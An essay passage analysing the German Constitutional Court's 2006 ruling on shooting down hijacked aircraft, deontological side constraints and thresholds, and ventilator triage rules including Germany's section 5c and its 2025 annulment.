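The law was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but also to a smaller incident. On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre, and two fighter jets followed him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after he got his call.

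Under the Act, the air force first had to monitor a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. If that failed, pilots could force it off course, make it land, threaten to use force or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed direct force only if the circumstances indicated that someone was going to use the aircraft to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. The order had to come from the Minister of Defence or the cabinet member standing in for him. The section set no minimum number of people on the ground who had to be in danger.

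The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, lists the complainants as four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain. The law professor Oliver Lepsius (2006) notes in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that one of them was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice president of the German parliament. The court let them challenge the law because they flew often and it would have been unreasonable to make them wait until the air force was about to shoot down an aircraft they were on.

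### Why the court struck it down

The court had two grounds, the first of which concerned the limits on the government's power to use the armed forces. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the armed forces help the federal states in a disaster, but not with military weapons. If the disaster affects more than one state, the whole cabinet must decide to send them, whereas the Act would usually have left that decision to a single minister. This ground was enough to make the section void, and Lepsius points out that the court could have stopped there. Parliament could have removed this obstacle by amending the constitution, but it cannot amend away the guarantee of human dignity, so the second ground, which rested on dignity, was much harder to overcome.

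Under the Basic Law, parliament may limit the right to life by statute if it has a good enough reason, but nothing can justify a violation of dignity. Lepsius explains that if the court had relied on the right to life alone in the hijacked-aircraft case, the government could have argued that it was sacrificing some lives to save more, and the judges would have had to weigh one group against the other. Relying on dignity ruled out that comparison. In an allocation program, the right to life would work like a finite penalty and dignity like a constraint.

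The court's test for dignity was whether the state treats a person as a "mere object". Passengers and crew on a hijacked aircraft can do nothing to change what happens to them. The hijackers already treat them as objects, and the court held that the state would do the same by shooting down the plane, because the people on board would be "killed as a means to save others". Lepsius thought the court's use of this test marked a quiet return to an approach from the 1950s. Since a 1975 decision on abortion, the court had tied dignity closely to life, which made questions about embryos and dying patients all-or-nothing. He welcomed the separation of dignity from life, though he suspected that the judges either did not want to announce it or had not noticed it.

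Defenders of the law argued, among other things, that people who board an aircraft presumably consent to the air force shooting it down if hijackers take it over. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction", and it surely is one as a claim about what passengers actually think. An airline could print the rule on every ticket, which would bring the argument closer to advance consent. But passengers would then be in the position of a member of Singer's society whose number has come up, and it would still be doubtful whether their earlier agreement bound them.

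Another reply was that the passengers are doomed anyway. This is the best defence, because if the crash is certain, holding fire gives the passengers only a few more minutes, while people on the ground may lose decades. The court answered that the constitution protects every life equally, however long it will last, and that officials can rarely be sure that nobody on board will survive. Müller (2018), in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror*, disagrees with the court on other points but accepts this one. He notes that people may value their last minutes especially highly, for prayer or a final telephone call. He also warns that a state that discounted the lives of people with little time left could go on to compare the ages of the passengers with those of the people on the ground. A survival lottery that took its donors only from the dying would depend on the same kind of discount.

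Some defenders also said that the passengers had become part of the weapon and had to accept being treated as such. The court rejected this as a plain denial that the victims are human beings. That seems right, since being inside a weapon does not make someone responsible for it.

The court did not decide whether citizens might have a duty to give up their lives if that were the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The Act dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the existence of the state, so no such duty could apply. The judges said that the state must use constitutional means to carry out its duty to protect people on the ground. Lepsius was struck by how briefly they discussed this duty to protect, since the interior minister, Otto Schily, had relied on it and the case was ideal for developing it.

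### Attackers and uncertain threats

The court held, however, that shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers would not violate anyone's dignity, because the state would be holding the attackers responsible for their own choices and they could save themselves at any time by giving up the plan. The section was void even for these cases, but only because the federal government lacked the power to pass it. The attackers do not consent to being shot any more than the passengers do. The court's rule differs from a simple consent constraint because it allows the state to kill people who have refused if they are responsible for the threat. This exception does not cover the healthy donor in Harris's lottery, who is not responsible for any threat.

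Uncertainty also counted against the law. A pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the court that fighter jets can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that the hijackers' aims can usually only be guessed at until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that messages pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, with room for error at each step. Lepsius considered the law largely symbolic and estimated that the air force would need half an hour to raise the alarm and reach the aircraft, while a plane can cross Germany in an hour.

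A program that maximised expected survivors would fire on surprisingly weak evidence. *Terror*, a play by the German lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach, provides convenient numbers. As Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Shooting down a hijacked plane to prevent worse* describes it, a military pilot kills 164 people on a hijacked aircraft to save 70,000 in a football stadium, and the audience decides whether he is guilty. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and suppose that a real attack would kill everyone in the aircraft and the stadium. Holding fire then costs 70,164 × *p* expected lives and firing costs 164, so the program fires whenever

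$$p > \frac{164}{70{,}164} \approx 0.0023$$

This is a chance of about 1 in 428. If 400 aircraft behaved suspiciously over the years and one was a real threat, the program would shoot down all 400. It would kill 65,600 people, all but 164 of them on harmless aircraft, and the result would still be a net gain by the program's own measure.

The judges found it inconceivable that a law could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially" when the facts are uncertain. The word "especially" implies that they would have struck down the law even if the facts had been certain.

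### Side constraints and separate persons

The philosopher Robert Nozick developed the best-known theory of rights that work in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights. Essential Scholars (2022) explain his idea of a side constraint by comparing "I can't be in two places at once", which describes a physical limit, with "I can't murder Bob", which describes an act that is possible but wrong.

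Nozick traced these constraints to "the fact of our separate existences". If doctors kill A to save Y and Z, A dies and other people benefit, and no larger person made up of all three is better off overall. "There is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others," Nozick wrote, in a passage that SuperSummary reproduces.

The separateness of persons is a good objection to Harsanyi's defence of the lottery, because that defence treats a gain in average welfare as a gain to one person. It is less clear that the objection protects A, since Y and Z have separate lives too, and nothing that happens to A afterwards will make up for the loss of theirs. To get from separateness to a ban on killing A, Nozick also has to assume that killing A wrongs him in a way that letting Y and Z die does not wrong them, an assumption Harris attacked.

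The evidence for that assumption comes mostly from judgements about cases, above all Thomson's surgeon. In 1985 Thomson used rights to explain why a bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate. The bystander redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and throwing a switch does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. The surgeon has to cut the young man open, which infringes his rights whatever good comes of it. A committed consequentialist can reject the judgement about the surgeon, but then has to explain why almost everyone makes it.

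### Violating a right to prevent more violations

The surgeon's five patients are dying of disease, so if the surgeon refuses to operate, more people die but nobody's right not to be killed is violated. The hijacked aircraft is a harder case for believers in side constraints, because the hijackers are about to murder the people on the ground. If the state holds fire out of respect for the right not to be killed, more people will have that right violated.

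Nozick himself asked how concern for a right could lead someone to refuse to violate it when one violation would prevent several others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of theories that hold some acts wrong even when they have the best results. The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a version of the paradox based on preferences on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera (2021). He argues that anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings is committed to preferring that the five killings take place.

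A third possibility makes this preference look worse. Suppose someone kills one person to prevent five murders but fails, so that all six die. Failing is far worse than succeeding, because five more people die. It seems only somewhat worse than doing nothing, because one more person dies. But if doing nothing is better than a successful rescue, and a successful rescue is far better than a failed one, then doing nothing must be far better than a failed rescue. The believer in constraints therefore has to say that the one additional killing makes a greater difference than five deaths.

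One answer is that a constraint limits what people may do, not which outcome they may hope for. A minister could refuse to give the order and still feel relieved that the aircraft had crashed in a field, killing only those on board. She could even be glad, for the sake of the people in the stadium, that somebody else had shot it down, while thinking that person had acted wrongly. This separates wrongness from preference, but it means sometimes hoping that other people will do wrong.

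Frances Kamm offers a deeper answer, and probably the best one. As Richardson (2008) explains in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, she thinks moral prohibitions give people a status, which she calls inviolability. If morality permitted killing one person to prevent five killings, all six people would be less inviolable, including the five who were saved, because it would be permissible to kill any of them whenever that would prevent enough other killings. Their status depends on what morality permits, not on how many killings occur. If the agent refuses and the five are murdered, their murderers have wronged them, but the five keep their status because morality never permitted the murders.

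Kamm's answer removes the apparent contradiction, because a person can respect this status without trying to minimise the number of murders. It is less clear whether her answer gives a reason to care about the status. A consequentialist can reply that people also have a status as beings worth saving, and that a morality which forbids the rescue gives the five less of that status. Critics have also argued that permitting killing in such cases need not lower anyone's moral status overall, because other things could raise it. Kamm will convince those who already think that protection from being killed matters more than a claim to be rescued, but she would not convince Harris's Y and Z.

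### Three accounts of using someone merely as a means

The court's phrase about killing people as a means comes from Kant's rule against using anyone merely as a means. Using people is usually harmless, as when a passenger uses a bus driver to cross town. Philosophers disagree about what makes some uses wrong, and consent plays a different role in each of three accounts.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that I use you merely as a means if you cannot consent to what I am doing, and that you can consent only if you could have stopped me by refusing. This condemns Harris's lottery, because officials would seize the donor whatever he said. Other accounts of possible consent are more lenient. Kleingeld (2020) points out in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that, in Christine Korsgaard's version, consent is impossible only when the nature of the act rules it out, as it does with a false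 promise. People can agree to give up their organs, so taking them from someone who has refused would not count as using him merely as a means. Parfit thought that Kant's principle requires only that the person could rationally consent. He argued that a man pushed off a footbridge to stop a trolley could rationally consent, because his death would save five people. The donor's refusal makes no difference on that reading, for which Kleingeld finds no support in Kant's text.

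Kleingeld's own account requires actual consent and focuses on the agent's reasoning. On her account, I use you merely as a means if I use you for my ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on your genuine consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who forces prisoners into dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner agrees because he believes the research will benefit humanity, but the dictator would have used him anyway. Kleingeld concludes that the dictator uses this prisoner, like the others, merely as a means.

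The same is true of a donor in Harris's lottery who goes to his death willingly, since the doctors would have taken him anyway. Singer's society is a harder case because its members agree when they join. Kleingeld notes that for Kant a servant can withdraw consent and end the contract, which suggests that a member who refuses at 40 may leave. But she does not settle whether consent to a general policy counts as consent to each application of it. A society that asked for consent again after every draw and accepted refusals would satisfy her principle if it did so out of respect for its members and not just to avoid trouble.

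Trivial cases are one objection to any account that always requires consent. If I look out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, or stand where a stranger's shadow keeps the sun out of my eyes, I use these people without their consent but hardly wrong them. In other cases, consent seems insufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor mother who agrees to become a rich man's personal slave in return for her children's education. She knows what he wants and why, and he has not threatened her, yet many people would say that he is using her merely as a means.

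The duty-based account handles both kinds of case. It holds that I use you merely as a means if, in using you, I violate a duty I owe you. Your consent can release me from some duties, such as the duty not to take your car, but it may not release me from a duty not to enslave you or kill you for my own purposes. Looking at your coat violates no duty, so I do not need your consent. If doctors owe the donor a duty not to kill him without his agreement, Harris's lottery uses him merely as a means. Singer's society might also use a member merely as a means, even when he goes willingly.

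The disadvantage is that we must know our duties before we can apply the account. Y and Z deny that doctors have a stronger duty not to kill A than to save their patients, so telling them that the lottery uses A merely as a means will not persuade them.

| Account | Lottery donor nobody has asked | Lottery donor who goes willingly | Passengers on the hijacked aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible consent (O'Neill) | Merely a means | Merely a means, if refusing would have changed nothing | Cannot refuse, but are they used? |
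| Actual consent (Kleingeld) | Merely a means | Merely a means, if the doctors would have taken him anyway | Not used |
| Duty-based | Merely a means | Depends on whether consent can cancel the duty not to kill | Not used, though the state may violate a duty to them |

### Sacrificed but not used

The last column contains the strongest objection to the court. Müller argues that the passengers are not a means to anything, because shooting down the aircraft would save the people on the ground just as well if only the hijackers were on board. The court itself accepted that the state may shoot down an aircraft with no innocent people in it. Thomson's disappearance test also implies that the state sacrifices the passengers without using them, since the rescue would still succeed if they vanished just before the missile struck.

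Some philosophers would define use even more narrowly. In an interview (Voorhoeve 2009, *Frances Kamm*), Kamm suggests that even in Thomson's looping-track case the agent may not be treating the man on the loop as a mere means, because turning the trolley first removes the threat that the five face from the front. The aircraft passengers' deaths do not contribute to the rescue at any stage, so the passengers are further from being used than the man on the loop.

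Müller adds that the court's reasoning would forbid too much. Civilians near a military target are also innocent and unable to escape, and the guarantee of dignity still applies in war. If killing such people always treated them as objects, Germany could never fight a defensive war that cost civilian lives. But its constitution permits defensive war, and the court had accepted in an earlier decision that the right to life does not rule out such deaths. The people on the ground are innocent too, and if letting them die also treats them as objects, the state violates an absolute right whether or not it shoots the plane down.

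Müller therefore thinks the state may weigh the passengers' right not to be killed by the state against the claim of people on the ground to its protection. He gives the passengers' right more weight, and would allow a shoot-down only if the crash were otherwise certain and imminent. Tatjana Hörnle's *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007) goes further. She considers it legitimate for state officials to save the greater number, because they have duties to both groups and she thinks talk of rights cannot resolve such a conflict. She argues that a private person who shot down the aircraft would commit a crime but should be excused.

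The objection is correct about the word "means", and it removes the court's most quotable reason, but it does not show that the state may fire. Foot thought her doctor may not release the gas that would kill the bystander, even though the doctor would not be using the bystander. Thomson's explanation of the surgeon's case also counts against firing the missile. Turning a trolley only moves an existing threat, but a missile fired into an occupied aircraft is a new threat, and firing it infringes the passengers' rights directly. The difference is less stark than in Foot's case because the passengers, unlike her bystander, are already in danger from the hijackers.

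Kant's principle also covers more than using people. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld discusses a mine whose chemical waste poisons a neighbour's well. An owner who deliberately used the well as a dump would be using the neighbour merely as a means. If he were just negligent, he would not be using her, but he would still fail to treat her as an end. Someone who defended the court on this basis would have to explain why the state fails to treat the passengers as ends if it fires, but does not fail to treat the people on the ground as ends if it holds back.

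A better defence starts from the fact that the court was judging a statute, not a single shot. Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) sets out a reading on which the wrong lies in giving officials the legal power to shoot. This fits the judgment well. The judges declined to say how criminal law should treat someone who shot down such an aircraft anyway, and said the decisive point was that parliament may not authorise the act or declare it lawful. This reading also brings the court close to Kamm, who thinks a permission to kill lowers people's status even if nobody acts on it. Section 14(3) applied to every passenger in Germany, although the air force never used it.

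This defence also has a drawback. Lepsius describes the judgment as denying parliament the right to make tragic choices, so that whoever has to act cannot rely on the law for support. That is right if shooting would be indefensible in every case. But if a pilot who saved 70,000 people would deserve an acquittal, he has to make a very hard decision alone and find out afterwards whether he was right.

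### How many lives are enough?

Many people who accept the court's view of an ordinary hijacking would hesitate over the stadium in *Terror*. Threshold views try to accommodate them by treating a right as forbidding killing one person to save five, but as open to being overridden when enough lives are at stake. Johnson (2020), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, uses a distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means doing so wrongly. An absolutist thinks every infringement is a violation, whereas a moderate thinks some infringements are permissible. The constraint does not disappear at the threshold, so the state might still owe the passengers' families an apology and compensation even if it was right to fire.

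Such a view is attractive because it avoids allowing a catastrophe for the sake of one person's rights, but it is hard to say where the threshold lies. If it is 1,000 lives, killing an innocent person is murder when it saves 999 people and permissible when it saves 1,000, even though the thousandth life is worth no more than the others. Someone who wanted to save the 999 could make the killing permissible by luring one more person into danger.

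It is also unclear what the threshold should count. Suppose it is a total of 1,000 lives saved, and that on ten separate occasions the state could kill one person to save 400. Each killing would be forbidden. Combining them into one operation that killed ten people and saved 4,000 would pass the threshold, although each victim would lose as much as before and the ratio of people saved to people killed would be the same.

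A ratio avoids this problem. In *Terror* the pilot saves about 427 people for each person he kills, so he may fire if the threshold is 400. But if twelve more passengers had boarded, the ratio would have fallen to 398 and he would have had to let 70,000 people die. A ratio also turns the right into something very like the finite penalty that a designer might subtract for each override. If the program kills *k* people to save *n*, and subtracts *L* for each person it kills, it goes ahead when

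$$n - k - Lk > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{n}{k} > 1 + L$$

A threshold of 400 is therefore the same as a penalty of 399, provided the program penalises only its own killings and not those it could prevent.

Uncertainty makes the choice of threshold matter more. If officials multiply the 70,000 by the probability that the threat is real, a threshold of 400 requires them to be about 94 per cent sure before they fire, while a threshold of 100 requires about 23 per cent. On the evidence that Vereinigung Cockpit described, a minister might often be 23 per cent sure but almost never 94 per cent, so whether the air force shoots would depend on a choice between two thresholds that nobody knows how to justify.

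Defenders of thresholds can reply that many sound distinctions have vague boundaries. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but there are clear cases on both sides, and five lives and 70,000 lives may be equally clear cases. This is a fair answer to the charge that the view is incoherent, but it is less help to someone who has to write the rule in advance. A jury can acquit the pilot in *Terror* without saying how many people would have been too few, but a program needs a value for *L* before it can compare any plans.

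## Taking a ventilator from one patient to save another

In early 2020 many hospitals prepared to take ventilators from some patients to give to others. This is a form of crisis triage, which means rationing treatment when there is too little for everyone who needs it. Intensive care units normally give priority to the sickest, but under crisis rules they favour the patients most likely to survive. Some of these rules also apply to patients already on a ventilator. Removing the ventilator deprives a patient of treatment rather than using the patient as a means to save others, but the patient may still die without having agreed to give it up.

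### From organ failure to a chance of survival

Many triage plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors give a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, circulation, blood clotting, liver, kidneys and brain), so the total runs from 0 for the healthiest to 24 for the sickest. They estimate the patient's chance of survival from how many earlier patients with similar scores died. *Serial Evaluation of the SOFA Score to Predict Outcome in Critically Ill Patients* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2001) followed 352 patients in Brussels. More than 80 per cent of those who started with a score above 11 died. At least half of the patients whose scores rose over the first 48 hours died, compared with fewer than 27 per cent of those whose scores fell.

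In 2015, the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law published guidelines that use both the score and its trend. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) note in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* that the guidelines' stated aim is to save the most lives. Adults with a score of 7 or less, or with only one failing organ, get a red code and the highest priority. Those with a score of 8 to 11 get a yellow code, and those with a higher score get a blue code. If several red patients have about the same chance of surviving, the hospital draws lots.

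Staff reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 hours, again after 120 hours, and every 48 hours from then on. Patients must be improving to keep their priority. If a red patient is waiting, a triage officer who is not treating either person can order a ventilator removed from a blue patient, or from a yellow one if there are no blue patients. The hospital tells the patient or the family but does not need their agreement. If everyone on a ventilator is red, nobody loses one.

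New York did not activate these rules in 2020, but the score would have been a poor guide if it had. *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score* (Raschke et al., 2021) examined the scores of 675 Covid patients just before they went on ventilators. SOFA's concordance index for predicting death was 0.59, only slightly better than chance (0.5). Age alone was a better predictor, at 0.66. SOFA probably did poorly partly because Covid often damaged the lungs long before other organs, so many patients had similar scores.

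The score can also be wrong about particular groups. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana and colleagues, 2021) found that it overestimated deaths among Black patients. The points for brain function depend partly on whether a patient can speak, so someone who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy can look sicker than they are.

### What one switch gains and costs

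Suppose Karl is on a hospital's last ventilator and has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Ines arrives, and would have an 80 per cent chance with the same machine. Either of them will certainly die without it. Moving the ventilator changes the expected number of survivors by

$$0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$$

Each switch saves half a life on average, so ten switches save about five more people. About eight of the ten new patients live, whereas three of the ten original patients would have lived if they had kept their ventilators. Those three die because staff took their ventilators away, and nobody will ever know which of the ten they were.

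The case for switching weakens quickly when predictions distinguish less clearly between patients. If the true chances of recovery were 50 and 60 per cent, ten switches would, on average, save six people and kill five who would have recovered, a net gain of one life. A score as weak as SOFA was in the pandemic will seldom separate patients like Karl and Ines by fifty percentage points.

The figure of one half also holds only if both patients are certain to die without the ventilator. Echenique and colleagues assume that untreated patients have some chance of surviving, which a ventilator multiplies. If it doubles Karl's chance from 15 to 30 per cent and Ines's from 40 to 80, there are 0.95 expected survivors when Ines has it and 0.70 when Karl does. Giving it to Ines rather than Karl then gains only 0.25 expected survivors, because she might have lived without it.

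### Whether numbers should decide when the machine is free

In the first case, Karl and Ines arrive together and neither has the ventilator yet. The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers should settle even much clearer cases. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance.

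Taurek argued that David would be permitted to keep the drug if it were his own, and that a stranger may do for David whatever David may do for himself. He also denied that five deaths add up to a larger loss, because nobody loses more than one life. This argument also relies on the separateness of persons, which Nozick used to oppose killing one person to save several. Taurek applied it to cases where nobody has to be killed, to oppose preferring to save the larger number.

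Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David may save himself because people may give their own lives extra weight. A doctor to whom all six are strangers has no such reason to favour David. This seems to refute Taurek's first argument.

Frances Kamm replies in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) without adding up losses. Suppose we can save either David or both Eve and Frank. David's death would be as bad as Eve's. It is worse if Eve and Frank both die than if only Eve does, so it is also worse than if only David does. Kamm recognized that ranking the outcomes this way does not yet prove that we should save the two, since fairness might still require giving David a chance.

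Scanlon tried to close that gap in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If the doctor would toss a coin between David and Eve, and still tosses it when Frank's life is also at stake, Frank can complain that his presence made no difference. David's claim and Eve's balance each other, so Frank's should break the tie. The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that Frank's claim breaks the tie only when combined with Eve's, and that Scanlon had promised to compare people's objections one at a time. Otsuka has a point about Scanlon's theory, but Frank's complaint is a good one whether or not it fits that theory.

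None of this settles the ventilator case, because there is only one person on each side and no one like Frank to break the tie. Ines has a better chance than Karl, but if Karl is one of the three in ten who would recover, he loses as much as she would. Someone who defends saving the greater number has to consider many cases together. In a hundred such pairs, always choosing the person with the better chance saves 80 people, while always choosing the other saves 30. Kamm's argument then applies to the two groups, although it still leaves room for a lottery.

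| Rule for the free ventilator | Karl's chance of living | Ines's chance of living | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance wins | 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Lottery weighted 3 to 8 in Ines's favour | 8% | 58% | 0.66 |
| Coin toss | 15% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Lottery weighted so that both are equally likely to live | 22% | 22% | 0.44 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who wants patients to have equal chances. A coin toss gives Karl and Ines the same chance of getting the ventilator but different chances of surviving. To equalise their chances of survival, the hospital would have to weight the draw eight to three in Karl's favour.

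Hospitals have used lotteries to allocate scarce treatment. The Humanistische Union's *Endstation Triage* describes how a lay committee in Seattle gave scarce dialysis places mainly to white Christian family men who were active in clubs, while a New York hospital drew lots to avoid such bias. One of the New York doctors later admitted that it had troubled him to turn away "deserving patients". Even if Taurek's argument is wrong, a lottery has the practical advantage of stopping doctors from acting on prejudices about who deserves to live.

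When the gap is as large as fifty points and the prediction is sound, Ines should get the free machine. Tossing a coin instead would lose a quarter of a life on average each time. When the gap is small or the score is poor, a lottery makes little difference to the expected number of survivors and protects people whose scores may be wrong. New York's colour codes follow roughly this pattern, though a code based on SOFA can put two people with very different real chances in the same band.

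Deciding when crisis rules should begin is also difficult. In normal times a hospital might follow a rule like Rawls's and help whoever is worst off. In Echenique and colleagues' model, that means Karl, because the lower of the two patients' survival chances is then 30 per cent instead of 15. Suppose the hospital switches to maximising survivors whenever welfare falls below 0.40. Under the normal rule, welfare is the chance of the worse-off patient, 0.30, so the hospital is in a crisis. Under the crisis rule, welfare is the average chance, 0.475, so the crisis is over and the hospital returns to the normal rule, which puts it back in a crisis.

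Echenique and colleagues avoid the loop by letting concern for the worst-off grow gradually with welfare. In their simplest version, the welfare *v* of a plan has to satisfy

$$v = (1 - v)\,\bar{x} + v\,x_{\min}$$

where *x̄* is the average chance of survival and *x*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest. Giving the ventilator to Ines then scores 0.36 and giving it to Karl 0.33, so Ines gets it. When there are nearly enough machines for everyone, the same formula favours the weaker patients. It has no term, however, for who is already on a ventilator.

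### Whether holding the machine changes the answer

If the hospital may give Ines the ventilator when she and Karl arrive together, it is hard to see why Karl should keep it only because he came ten minutes earlier. Both patients' needs and chances of recovery are the same in either case. Early arrival often reflects luck, or living near a hospital and having a car. This is a strong argument, and the best one, that withholding a ventilator and withdrawing it are equivalent.

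Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu added a practical argument in *A Costly Separation between Withdrawing and Withholding Treatment in Intensive Care* (2014). Doctors who cannot stop a treatment for the sake of another patient may be reluctant to start it. A doctor who expects a patient like Ines tonight might leave the ventilator idle when Karl arrives this afternoon. Karl would then lose even the two days in which he could have shown he was recovering.

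Medical ethics has long held that withdrawing a treatment is no worse than withholding it, but this doctrine gives less support here than it seems to. Doctors ordinarily withdraw a ventilator because the patient refuses it or because it can no longer help. Karl has not refused, and a treatment with a 30 per cent chance of success is not futile. The only reason to disconnect him is that somebody else would benefit more. Defenders of the doctrine can answer that this would also have been the only reason to withhold the ventilator from him at the start, so opponents need to explain why already having it matters.

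The German constitutional lawyer Hans-Georg Dederer argues in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* (2021) that when the ventilator is free, both patients ask the state for protection, but it can help only one. Once Karl is connected, Ines still has a claim to protection, but Karl has a right against interference. Dederer adds that the two are equally helpless only while neither has a ventilator.

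This is the best argument on the other side, and it explains why disconnecting Karl feels like an attack. But Karl needs the hospital's nurses, drugs and oxygen every hour, so he is asking for more than to be left alone. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) that someone who stops providing aid that has to continue in order to work usually lets the recipient die rather than killing them. On that view, the hospital lets Karl die, as it would have done if it had never connected him, whereas a stranger who unplugged the ventilator would kill him.

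Karl may still have a claim that Ines lacks. He and his family have begun to rely on the treatment, and being on a ventilator would give little security if doctors could take it away whenever somebody healthier arrived. These are reasons to require a clear gain before switching. With a penalty *L* for each withdrawal without consent, the hospital switches only when

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{current}} > L$$

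When *L* is 0.2, Ines gets Karl's ventilator, but a patient with a 60 per cent chance of survival does not get one from a patient with a 50 per cent chance. A complete ban on withdrawal would instead be a constraint.

Some hospitals would prefer to get consent in advance by telling patients that the ventilator is a trial that staff may end after 48 hours. This is more honest than surprising them later, but the consent is weak because the alternative is death and many patients arrive unconscious. People with serious chronic illnesses can also foresee that they are more likely to be in Karl's position than in Ines's, so the general argument that the policy improves everyone's odds is not true of them.

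### Ventilators that belong to their users

McMahan's distinction matters when the hospital does not own the ventilator. Some people with muscular dystrophy or spinal injuries live at home for decades with their own ventilators. New York's guidelines exempt people in long-term care facilities from having their ventilators taken, but a long-term user who enters an acute hospital is subject to the same triage rules as everyone else. Disability advocates warned in 2020 that users might lose their ventilators if they sought help for an infection, and that some would stay at home and risk dying there.

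A program designed to maximise survivors would strongly favour taking such a machine. Suppose a surge lasts sixty days and each Covid patient needs a ventilator for ten. If each patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on it, one machine could treat six in turn and save nearly five, rather than only its owner. The arithmetic is almost the same as in Thomson's surgeon case. The trend rule makes matters worse for owners, because someone who will always need a ventilator can never show that they will soon stop needing it.

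Joel Michael Reynolds, Laura Guidry-Grimes and Katie Savin argued in *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* (2021) that taking a personal ventilator is a direct assault on the user's bodily and social integrity. Users build their movements and daily lives around the machine, so the three writers consider it closer to a part of the body than to hospital equipment. If they are right, the hospital would be using the owner to save other patients, because it needs something that belongs to her body and would have nothing to give them if she and her ventilator had never existed.

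Someone who doubts that a ventilator is literally part of its owner's body can still think she should keep it. She did not receive it from a shared pool, and the hospital would not be withdrawing its own aid by taking it. Taking it is much closer to killing than disconnecting Karl is. The federal civil rights office at the Department of Health and Human Services supported this distinction in 2020, when it resolved a complaint against Tennessee's triage plan. The revised plan said hospitals should not reallocate ventilators that patients bring for their own use.

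Samuel Bagenstos, a legal scholar, argued in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020) that plans which give people lower priority because of existing disabilities are unlawful discrimination, including when the ventilator belongs to the hospital. His argument applies to Karl's place in the queue as well as to whether Karl keeps the ventilator, so protecting personal ventilators does not fully answer it. A similar argument changed the law in Germany.

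### Germany's ban on withdrawal

Germany had no triage law when the pandemic began. Most hospitals looked to recommendations from DIVI, an association of intensive-care and emergency specialists. The recommendations gave priority to patients who were more likely to survive their current illness. To estimate a patient's chances, doctors were to consider other serious illnesses and general frailty. A group of disabled and chronically ill people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that nothing protected them if doctors misjudged their chances.

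The court agreed in *Benachteiligungsrisiken von Menschen mit Behinderung in der Triage* (2021). It accepted short-term survival as a criterion, but found a real risk that doctors would treat a disability as a sign of a poor prognosis. It held that the legislature had violated the constitution by doing nothing about this risk, and had to act without delay. The legislature could choose how to do so, for example by setting criteria, requiring several doctors to decide together or improving doctors' training.

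The court's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft forbade weighing lives against each other. According to Dederer, the judges later said this principle does not automatically rule out criteria for distributing scarce treatment. This makes sense, because a doctor who gives the last free ventilator to Ines does not attack Karl. The court did not discuss taking a ventilator from someone already using it, whose position is closer to that of the aircraft's passengers.

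Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress's article *Germany* sets out the law's terms. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care normally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also excluded machines already in use from new triage decisions, so Karl would have kept his ventilator whatever Ines's chances were.

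This metric was narrower than the one in Italy, where doctors' advice in 2020, quoted by Echenique and colleagues, also counted life expectancy. The narrower metric ruled out using age as a shortcut, even though age had predicted Covid deaths better than SOFA. A defender could accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of equal treatment, just as Harris accepted fairness rules that made his lottery save fewer lives.

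The ban on withdrawal was more controversial. Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) argued that the ban made the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Patients usually reach intensive care one at a time, so the first to arrive takes the last bed and keeps it, and nobody compares survival chances. This is a serious objection to a law meant to allocate care by survival chances, but it is slightly overstated, because in a long surge several people may be waiting when a bed becomes free, and the statute would then govern the choice between them.

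Fourteen emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged section 5c with the support of Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. They said it violated their freedom of conscience and freedom to practise their profession. On 23 September 2025 the court declared the section void, with two of the eight judges dissenting. It rejected the complaint about conscience because the doctors had not described specific treatment decisions. But it found that the section interfered with their professional freedom, which only a valid statute could justify, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. The court reasoned that parliament may legislate to fight a pandemic, but that triage rules deal with a pandemic's consequences and are a matter for the states.

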